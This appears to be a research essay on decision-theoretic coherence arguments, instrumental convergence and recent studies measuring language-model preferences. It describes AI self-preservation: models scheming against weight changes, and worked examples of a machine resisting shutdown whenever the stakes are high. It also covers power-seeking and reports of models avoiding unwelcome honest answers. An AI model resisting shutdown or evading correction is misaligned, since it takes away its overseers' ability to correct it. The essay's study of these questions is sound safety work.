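A capable agent can obey all the axioms without caring about outcomes in the everyday sense, meaning the results of its actions. Levine presents the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as the classical coherence theorem but allows its outcomes to be *trajectories*, which are complete histories that include everything the agent observes and does.

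Suppose a machine can make two diamonds by lying to a supplier or one diamond honestly. It values each diamond at 1 and its own lying at −5. The dishonest option is worth −3 in total and the honest one 1, so it tells the truth. A utility function over trajectories can represent this machine because a trajectory includes the lie, but no utility function that depends only on the number of diamonds could, because two diamonds would always be better than one.

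The same choice arises under Bolker's theorem, which doesn't require complete trajectories. The theorem assigns desirabilities to events such as "I lie", "the vault holds two diamonds" and "I work honestly for a year and then retire", but it doesn't identify any of them as the agent's goal. "I lie" might have a desirability of −3 because the machine dislikes lying, or because it cares only about diamonds and expects to lose some if the supplier finds out.

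So the word "outcomes" in the third step of the argument restricts an agent's goals less than it seems to. The theorems don't show that a coherent agent cares only about final results. They do apply if outcomes can be whole histories or arbitrary events, but then the agent's goals can be about almost anything.

### The robot that only twitches

In 2018 Shah pointed out that this rules out little. A robot that twitches its left or right arm once a second for four seconds can produce 16 different sequences. If it twitches left, right, right, left, and we assign a utility of 1 to that sequence and 0 to the other 15, the robot has maximised utility perfectly. We can do the same for any other sequence. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes more generally that any behaviour is consistent with coherence, because an agent could value its actual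 history above every other.

We can do the same with event preferences. Let the desirability of any event be the probability, given that event, that the robot twitches left, right, right, left. If all 16 four-twitch sequences are equally probable at the start, "I twitch left first" has desirability 1/8 and "I twitch right first" has desirability 0. After the robot twitches left, "I twitch right next" has desirability 1/4 and "I twitch left next" has desirability 0. The robot performs the sequence by choosing the more desirable event each time.

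These desirabilities obey the averaging formula because conditional probabilities do. They also satisfy impartiality, and adding coin tosses that the robot doesn't care about can make the collection atomless. The trick is easier in Jeffrey's theory because acts are already among the things an agent values, whereas in Savage's model one might object that a twitch is an act and not an outcome.

Joe Carlsmith argues in *On expected utility* (2022) that expected utility theory isn't trivial. Whether something has preferences, and what they are, is a separate question from whether a given set of preferences fits some utility function, and the answer to the second question is often no. For example, nobody can assign numbers to puppies, flowers and mud so that puppies beat flowers, flowers beat mud and mud beats puppies.

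The trick with the robot relies on our uncertainty about whether it has preferences at all. Carlsmith imagines God taking a twitching man outside the world and offering him two buttons. One creates a world where he twitches in exactly this way, and the other a world where he is healthy. The man wouldn't reliably press the first button, but would twitch until he happened to hit one. So it is wrong to say he wants to twitch, even though we can write down a utility function that his twitching maximises.

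A separate reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, grants that every object in the universe maximises some utility function, but argues that an agent will seem goal-directed if modelling it as a maximiser is a good idea. Modelling the twitching robot this way doesn't help, because we have to list its twitches to write down its utility function, and so we learn nothing beyond the behaviour we have already seen. But a chess program's goal of winning takes one word to state and helps us predict its moves in positions we have never seen.

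This is a good reply, and it works equally well for desirabilities. But it changes the argument, because the claim that a capable AI will have goals that are simple to state and useful for prediction doesn't follow from the axioms. It needs evidence about how people build and train AI. Shah thinks there are plausible arguments, not based on coherence, that AI systems will be goal-directed. Grace argues that coherence does push agents towards goal-directed behaviour.

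### Other stable kinds of mind

If the axioms don't require every capable agent to maximise expected utility, several kinds of mind may be stable. Anna Salamon raised this possibility in 2024 in *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* A VNM-agent, in Salamon's sense, has a fixed utility function and always chooses whatever gives it the most expected utility. Language models sometimes act like VNM-agents, for example by scheming to prevent changes to their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Salamon asks whether any sufficiently intelligent mind would become a VNM-agent, or whether the models are imitating people's predictions about AI.

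Salamon tentatively offers an economy as an example of another stable kind of mind. It gets better at getting things done over time, but has no fixed utility function because its members gain and lose wealth. It also violates the independence axiom, a point Salamon credits to Scott Garrabrant. Suppose a farmer and a merchant have 50 coins each and want different things. If a flood is impossible, they have equal influence on what the economy produces. If a flood might come, the farmer spends 30 coins preparing for it. If the year is dry after all, the merchant has more influence than the farmer. So the possibility of a flood has changed what the economy produces in a dry year, which independence forbids.

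Salamon admits to knowing of no mathematical account of how an economy would protect itself from invaders or thieves. But there is no such account of how a maximiser would stop new goals from taking over parts of its own processor, either. Salamon warns that other stable kinds of mind might be just as deadly.

In the discussion, one commenter thought the threat of sure losses was still a good reason to obey the axioms. Whatever people want, the commenter argued, they shouldn't pay for a taxi from New York to San Francisco and another one back, unless they enjoy the ride. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that this reasoning is circular unless we already know that the agent cares only about where it ends up. A third commenter suggested treating the threat of losses as one of several pressures on an agent, since minds also have limited time to think, and keeping promises may make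 it easier to cooperate with others.

Someone who co-wrote *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* recommended the Jeffrey–Bolker framework to Salamon as a different way of describing minds. The framework relaxes some of the assumptions Salamon questioned, since Jeffrey's agent can care about how it makes decisions as well as what they lead to. But an agent that obeys Bolker's axioms and chooses the most desirable act still maximises an expectation, and Salamon was looking for something that isn't a maximiser.

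Byrnes also gave a reason to expect AI systems that care mainly about the future. An AI that cares only about the number of paperclips in the distant future will, other things equal, make more of them than one that also wants people to stay in control. Salamon doubted that such an agent would fill the world with copies of itself. An agent that wanted to explore one branch of mathematics might do better by creating researchers who love all of mathematics, because it wouldn't have to supervise them.

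### Power

The last step of the coherence argument relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some things are useful for a wide range of goals. An agent that wants diamonds, paperclips or world peace will usually do better if it stays switched on, has more resources and keeps its present goal.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the idea of a convergent goal precise. In his model, an agent makes a series of choices that lead to one of finitely many outcomes, and it maximises expected utility over those outcomes. To represent our ignorance of the agent's goals, he picks its utility function at random, without favouring any outcome. Roughly, something is a convergent goal if it would help the agent under most of the utility functions he could pick.

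Suppose a machine can let people switch it off, or stay on and then choose between making diamonds and making paperclips. If each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it has a two-thirds chance of preferring to stay on. Tarsney shows that power, defined in several ways, is a convergent goal to varying degrees. He also proves that many options can't be ranked by how much power they give, so knowing that power is a convergent goal often doesn't help us predict what an agent will do. It helps more when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

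Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. He is sceptical of the argument that training will eliminate agents that suffer sure losses, and cites criticism of it by Thornley and by the philosopher Adam Bales. He also assumes that the agent's choices depend only on what can still happen. This excludes agents that follow Thornley's policy, because their choices also depend on which options they have already turned down.

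Replacing outcomes with events doesn't remove the tendency to seek power. If we split "I make diamonds" into making them by two different methods, and treat each of the four resulting possibilities as equally likely to be the machine's favourite, the chance that it prefers to stay on rises from two thirds to three quarters. We could keep splitting events in an atomless collection, so no such figure is the right one. Still, finer events increase the tendency in this example, because the machine has choices only if it stays on.

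An agent with a definite goal can have a reason to resist shutdown without any such counting. Suppose a machine values "the vault is full of diamonds" at 10 and the alternative at 0. If it resists being switched off, it will fill the vault with probability 0.9. If it doesn't resist, people will fill the vault for it with probability 0.2. Resisting therefore has a value of 9 and allowing the shutdown has a value of 2, so the machine resists without having considered any complete world.

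With event preferences, the machine's designers can also try to make it dislike the act of resisting. If this dislike lowers the value of resisting by 8, resisting is worth only 1 and the machine allows the shutdown. But the machine will still resist if the stakes are high enough. If a full vault is worth 100, resisting is worth 90 − 8 = 82 and allowing the shutdown is worth 20.

Thornley proposes a remedy that doesn't depend on the stakes and deliberately uses preferential gaps. Designers would train an AI to have preferences between possible futures in which people switch it off at the same time, but none between futures in which they switch it off at different times. The AI wouldn't prefer a longer future, however many diamonds it contained. Thornley argues that, given some further conditions, such an AI would do useful work but would never give anything up to delay its shutdown. In 2025,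 Thornley and colleagues reported that a training method for this worked well on simple reinforcement-learning agents.

Thornley's proposal requires a capable AI to keep the gaps in its preferences. It can do so without falling into a money pump if it never chooses anything worse than an option it has turned down. An agent that obeys Bolker's axioms can't have these gaps, because it must rank long futures against short ones. For Thornley's purpose, whether an AI's preferences are complete matters more than whether it values outcomes or events. Jeffrey's theory in its standard form requires completeness, as do the theories it was meant to replace.

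## Whether behaviour reveals an agent's goals

An AI's designers will mostly have to infer what it wants from what it chooses. Even if they could observe every preference of an agent that obeys Bolker's axioms, they might not be able to identify a single utility function as the agent's own. By Bolker's theorem, some pair of probability and desirability functions fits the agent's ranking of events, but other pairs usually fit just as well.

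### One ranking, several pairs

Jeffrey and Bolker made this point in the 1960s, and Vladimir Nesov made a similar one on LessWrong in 2009. Nesov described each event by its probability P and by Q = P × V, where V is the event's desirability and Q is the quantity Bolker called v. Scott Garrabrant later represented this geometrically, and Demski wrote up his version in 2018. Each event is an arrow from a common starting point, running P units to the right and Q units up, or down if Q is negative. P and Q both add up over incompatible events, so if A and B are incompatible, laying their arrows end to end gives the arrow for "A or B". An arrow's slope, Q/P, is the event's desirability, so the agent prefers one event to another when its arrow has the higher slope.

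Rotating the whole picture about the starting point doesn't change how the arrows add up, and it keeps their slopes in the same order as long as no arrow turns past the vertical. The new values of P and Q therefore represent the same ranking.

In Demski's example, a walker comes to a fork in the road. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city, worth 1, and the right path to bandit country, worth −1. In Right World, the left path leads to a swamp, worth −0.5, and the right path to a pleasant village, worth 0.5. The walker thinks the two worlds are equally likely and is equally likely to take either path in each, so each of the four combinations has probability 0.25. A rotation of 30° gives

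P′ = P cos 30° − Q sin 30°

Q′ = P sin 30° + Q cos 30°.

For the golden city, P′ is 0.25 × 0.866 − 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.092, and Q′ is about 0.342. Its new desirability, Q′/P′, is 3.73.

| Event | P | Q | V | P′ | Q′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World (city) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.092 | 0.342 | 3.73 |
| Left path, Right World (swamp) | 0.25 | −0.125 | −0.5 | 0.279 | 0.017 | 0.06 |
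| Right path, Left World (bandits) | 0.25 | −0.25 | −1 | 0.342 | −0.092 | −0.27 |
| Right path, Right World (village) | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.154 | 0.233 | 1.51 |
| Left path | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.371 | 0.358 | 0.97 |
| Right path | 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.25 | 0.496 | 0.142 | 0.29 |

The new probabilities add up to 0.866 instead of 1, but dividing every P′ and Q′ by 0.866 corrects this without changing any desirability. The walker still goes left, and the order of all six events is unchanged.

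The description of the walker's mind is very different, however. Originally, the choice of path gave no evidence about which world the walker was in. After the rotation, if the walker takes the left path, Right World is 75 percent likely (0.279/0.371), and if the walker takes the right path, Left World is 69 percent likely. To compensate, the difference in value between the paths grows from 2 to 4 in Left World and from 1 to about 1.45 in Right World. (Demski gave the last figure as 0.9, which doesn't match the other numbers in his example.) In effect, the walker now thinks the golden city is less likely but values it more.

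There are limits to this freedom. The golden city's arrow starts at 45°, so a rotation of 45° would reduce its probability to zero. In general, every alternative pair has the form

P′ = P × (cV + d) and V′ = (aV + b)/(cV + d),

where ad − bc is positive and cV + d is positive for every event. Apart from the usual choice of zero and unit, this leaves one number free, the ratio of c to d. The gambler at the doubtful casino, whose unlimited desirabilities could be replaced with bounded ones, was another case of the same formula.

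Only one probability function would remain if we also assumed that desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, that the agent ranks all of Savage's acts and obeys his axioms, or that we already know how the probabilities of two events with different desirabilities compare.

Waiting for the agent to learn something doesn't help. When it learns that E is true, it ranks A where it previously ranked "A and E", and both pairs already agree on that ranking.

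### Is it only a trick?

Some readers doubted that the rotation was more than neat mathematics. One suspected that any ranking can be written as a ratio of two quantities, and saw no reason to call the denominator "probability". But the two quantities here, P and Q, must also be additive over incompatible events, which is a strong requirement.

Nesov showed that a preference ranking can limit which probabilities fit it. Suppose A, B and C are mutually exclusive, and an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but prefers "B or C" to "A or C". If all three were equally probable, no desirabilities would fit, because "A or C" would have to be better than "B or C". But unequal probabilities can fit. For example, if A, B and C have probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 and desirabilities 10, 8 and 0, then "A or C" has desirability 5 and "B or C" about 7.1. So the ranking contains some information about the agent's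 beliefs, but not enough to determine them completely.

Another reader preferred the physicist E. T. Jaynes's approach, which derives the laws of probability from conditions on reasonable belief and brings in values only later. This gives probability a meaning independent of values, but we still can't tell which of the two walkers we are watching, because the second walker's probabilities, once they add up to 1, obey the same laws as the first's.

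Knowing the walker's evidence can help us choose between descriptions. One reader asked how the choice of path could be correlated with a hidden fact about the world. Another noted that if the walker thinks the two are independent, this rules out the rotated probabilities. Demski agreed that the correlation was strange, but replied that it follows from the axioms, and that theories such as Savage's exclude it only by "cheating". That criticism seems too harsh. If we know that the walker has good evidence that the path and the world are unrelated, and responds sensibly to evidence, we have a reason to prefer the first description, though the ranking alone doesn't provide it.

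The same ambiguity arises in finance. Suppose an investor thinks a boom and a recession are equally likely, but an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to them in a recession. Ignoring interest, they will pay up to 67 cents for a contract that pays a dollar in a recession, and 33 cents for one that pays a dollar in a boom. Someone who valued a dollar equally in both cases but thought a recession was twice as likely as a boom would pay the same prices. Traders routinely use such "risk-neutral" probabilities to price contracts without treating them as forecasts.

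Demski later commented that, in retrospect, much of his point was that an agent can have expected values without a utility function, which was also the idea behind his case against utility functions. The rotation also suggested to him that a probability may partly measure how much an agent cares about a possibility. The example supports this second idea less well, because it shows only that preferences alone don't fully separate belief from caring. An agent's evidence and reasoning might still separate them.

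### Using someone's values with different beliefs

As long as an agent acts for itself, it makes no practical difference which pair of probability and utility functions we attribute to it, but the choice matters when an AI infers a person's values and then acts for them using its own, better-informed beliefs.

Suppose the left path is worth 0.9 in one world and −0.9 in the other, and the right path is worth 0.05 in both. If all four combinations are equally likely, the walker prefers to go right, by 0.05 to 0. After a rotation of 30°, the left path is worth about 3.08 in the first world and −0.21 in the second, and the right path is worth 0.65 in both. Combined with the rotated probabilities, these values still rank the right path higher. But suppose an AI attributes these desirabilities to the walker and combines them with its own belief that each world is equally likely whichever path the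 walker takes. It will value the left path at about 1.43 and wrongly send the walker left.

The example also shows that whether the rotation changes an agent's choices depends on the agent's decision rule. An agent that follows the causal rule weights each world by its overall probability, whichever path it takes. It goes right with the original numbers but left with the rotated ones, where left scores about 1.00 and right about 0.65. So a causal agent's choices can distinguish between pairs of probability and utility functions that give the same ranking of events.

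Inferring values is harder still if the agent makes mistakes, because an observer has to decide which of its choices reflect what it wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that favouring the simplest explanation of the agent's behaviour doesn't solve this problem.

Similar difficulties arise when people with different beliefs share a machine. If their beliefs were the same, the machine could give each person's utility a fixed weight and maximise the sum, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch showed that fixed weights don't work in general when beliefs differ. Suppose one person thinks the chance of rain is 0.9, another thinks it is 0.1, and they start with equal influence. The best joint plans give the first person nine times as much weight as the second if it rains, and the reverse if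 it stays dry. Both can welcome this in advance because each expects to gain influence.

Demski suggested averaging the owners' arrows, though he hadn't worked out the details. Averaging reproduces the shift in influence. After rain, the first owner's desirabilities count nine times as much, because that owner's arrows for rainy events are longer. But averaging also gives an owner more influence over the value of acts they consider likely.

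Suppose Ann and Ben are planning a trip. Ann values the train at 10 and the coach at 9, and thinks they will take the train with probability 0.1 and the coach with probability 0.8. Ben values the train at 1 and the coach at 0, and gives the train probability 0.8 and the coach 0.1. Both prefer the train. Averaging their arrows values the train at (0.1 × 10 + 0.8 × 1)/0.9 = 2 and the coach at (0.8 × 9 + 0.1 × 0)/0.9 = 8, so the coach ranks higher. Averaging can therefore overrule a preference they share. It avoids this if they agree on how likely each available act is, given what they have observed, because then their relative weights are the same for every act.

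### Asking language models what they prefer

Since 2025, several groups have tried to measure the preferences of language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) presented 23 models with pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot". The prompt introduced the two options as observations about the world and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, then fitted a utility to each description. They let each utility vary randomly around an average, so that a model would choose more consistently between two descriptions whose averages were far apart.

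A utility function fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of options formed a preference cycle. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. In one disturbing result, the fitted utilities implied that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

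Although the prompt is about states of the world, a sentence about a parrot leaves almost everything else about the world unspecified. It describes an event in Jeffrey's sense, and how good the event is depends on what else is likely to be true if it happens. The model's answers therefore rank events given its beliefs and don't give us a utility for any complete world.

One of Mazeika and colleagues' tests fits this interpretation well. They found that the value of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was roughly the average value of the possible winners, weighted by their chances. The averaging formula requires this, so two models with the same opinion of each candidate could value the victory differently if they disagreed about which Democrat was likely to win.

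The fitted exchange rate between lives in different countries could likewise reflect beliefs as well as values, because a sentence about saving lives in Japan may suggest different circumstances from the same sentence about the United States. A model that chose this way when real lives were at stake would still be worrying, but the remedy might be different if beliefs were the cause.

### How coherent are the answers?

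Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether such preferences carry over to slightly different cases. They turned 100 of the descriptions into series of seven versions, each version having more of whatever makes the event desirable than the one before. They compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, asking each question 20 times. If a model prefers version five to version four, it shouldn't choose version four over some statement and then choose that statement over version five.

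When the models compared two steps of the same seven-step ladder, they picked the better one 97 percent of the time on average. But when they compared each step with the same unrelated statement, their preference for the step never fell as the steps improved in only 59.5 percent of cases, ranging from 10.1 to 80.1 percent across the 16 model configurations. The drops in the other cases violate the ordering condition whether the options are worlds or events.

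This test counts a single small dip as a failure. The lowest-scoring model passed only 10.1 percent of the time, even though curves with no reversals accounted for 96 percent of the variation in its choices. But a model that gives the same answer at every step passes automatically. This may have helped Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had the highest score but unusually flat curves. The results are good evidence that the models' preferences are imperfect, but the 59.5 percent figure is a poor measure of how imperfect they are.

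Ajayi and colleagues also questioned whether larger models are more coherent. Without reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 41.3 percent and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54.1 percent. With reasoning, they scored 58.6 and 74.3 percent. Turning reasoning on raised the scores of five of the six models tested both ways, but lowered GLM-4.5-Hybrid's from 79.5 to 70.7 percent.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the link with capability, using a different kind of test in which 20 models had to begin whichever task they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences, with a correlation of −0.67. Some models strongly favoured whichever option appeared in a particular position, which can create cycles. Without those models, the correlation for questions was −0.60. For professional tasks it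 was −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

The preferences were often surprising. The models tended to choose shorter versions of tedious tasks, and they avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear. Answering a question is itself an event that a model can have preferences about, so a model might avoid these questions because it dislikes giving unwelcome answers, or because it expects such answers to do little good.

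Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the preferences models show in their choices also motivate them to work harder. They fitted utilities to some of a model's choices, and these predicted 94.4 percent of the rest. Then they asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was judged best. Other models judged the work without knowing what the sponsor had promised. Work done for an outcome the model ranked highly beat work done for one it ranked low 51.2 percent of the time, no better than chance.

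The models could do better work when directly told to make an effort, and that work won 76.8 percent of comparisons. Promising to fund something harmful made their work worse, so at least some consequences affected their output.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices shouldn't be taken as evidence of motives that operate in other settings. The warning is sensible, but their experiment doesn't show that the models are indifferent to the outcomes. An agent has a reason to work harder for a reward only if it believes that the reward is real and that effort will make it more likely. A model that believed the sponsor was fictional could value the promised outcome highly and still write the same essay.

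### Measuring beliefs separately

An obvious remedy is to ask a model what it believes as well as what it would choose. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to medical diagnoses. If a model thinks the chance of illness is 0.5, declaring the patient ill makes sense as long as missing an illness is at least as bad as a false alarm. If it thinks the chance is 0.2, missing an illness has to be at least four times as bad.

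The researchers asked four models for the probability of illness and, separately, for a decision, with the option to defer. They then worked out which costs best explained the decisions. Combined with the stated probabilities, these costs matched 61 to 82 percent of each model's decisions. The costs the models reported matched only 24 to 60 percent, so asking a model about its values was less informative than observing its decisions.

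But when Yamin and colleagues included the correct probability in the prompt, the values inferred from the models' choices changed as well as the beliefs. The models acted as if deferring had become worse compared with a wrong diagnosis. Assuming that only the beliefs had changed gave poor predictions of how much the information would help.

This method also relies on the model reporting the probability it actually uses. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) tests this without needing to know the model's utilities. If the reported probability contains everything the model knows about whether a patient is ill, an observer who has that probability shouldn't be able to predict the illness any better by also seeing the model's decision. The decisions did improve the predictions, though only slightly for the strongest models. The test assumes that utility depends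 only on the decision and whether the patient is ill. Without that assumption, any behaviour would fit some utility function, as with the twitching robot.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer models' beliefs from many answers at once. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability. Others asked for a decision and specified the stakes, for example by saying that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm. That is equivalent to telling the model to act whenever the probability is above one third. For the most capable models, a single number per case, inferred from some of the answers, predicted the others well. These numbers put pairs of cases in the right order typically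 80 to 95 percent of the time.

Varying the stakes in this way helps with the problem of the two walkers. If we know how much better one result is than another, we can work out the probability at which an agent should change its decision, and so learn what it believes. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) conversely takes the models' stated chances of success as given and fits utility curves to their decisions to accept or decline contracts. The models' decisions were roughly rational by this standard, and their fitted utilities rose with profit.

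However, the prompt set the stakes in Smolin and Wilder's experiment. If a model follows such instructions well, its behaviour reveals the beliefs it uses when pursuing the user's goals, but may not reveal the model's own goals.

### Tests based on representation theorems

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) proposes using representation theorems to test models and perhaps to train them. The usual versions require a ranking of infinitely many options, but economists have found versions that apply to a finite number of choices. A model's choices pass the relevant test exactly when they can be explained by a set of beliefs, a utility function, or both, of the kind the theorem covers.

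Suppose a model has $4 to spend on tea and coffee. When tea costs $2 and coffee costs $1, it buys two teas. When the prices are reversed, it buys two coffees. Each time, it could have bought the other pair for $2 and had $2 left to buy more. No utility function that increases with the amount of each drink can explain both choices. A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat extends this test to any number of such choices, and a score measures how close they come to passing it. This model would score 0.5, where 1 is perfect. Andrews cites an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997, though it had only two goods to choose from at a time.

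Another proposed test, based on a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, examines beliefs and values together. A model divides its money among contracts that pay out in different states of the world, at varying prices. It passes if and only if its choices can be explained by some set of probabilities and a single utility function for money, under which more money is always better and risk is never valued for its own sake. Andrews found no published test of this kind on language models.

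Passing the test would show that some beliefs and values fit the model's choices, but not which ones the model has. Andrews also mentions a version that lets the value of money differ between states. That is reasonable if a dollar is more useful in a recession, but it brings back the ambiguity about the investor. A model that paid 67 cents for the recession contract and 33 cents for the boom contract could pass whether it assigned a higher probability to a recession or placed more value on money in one.
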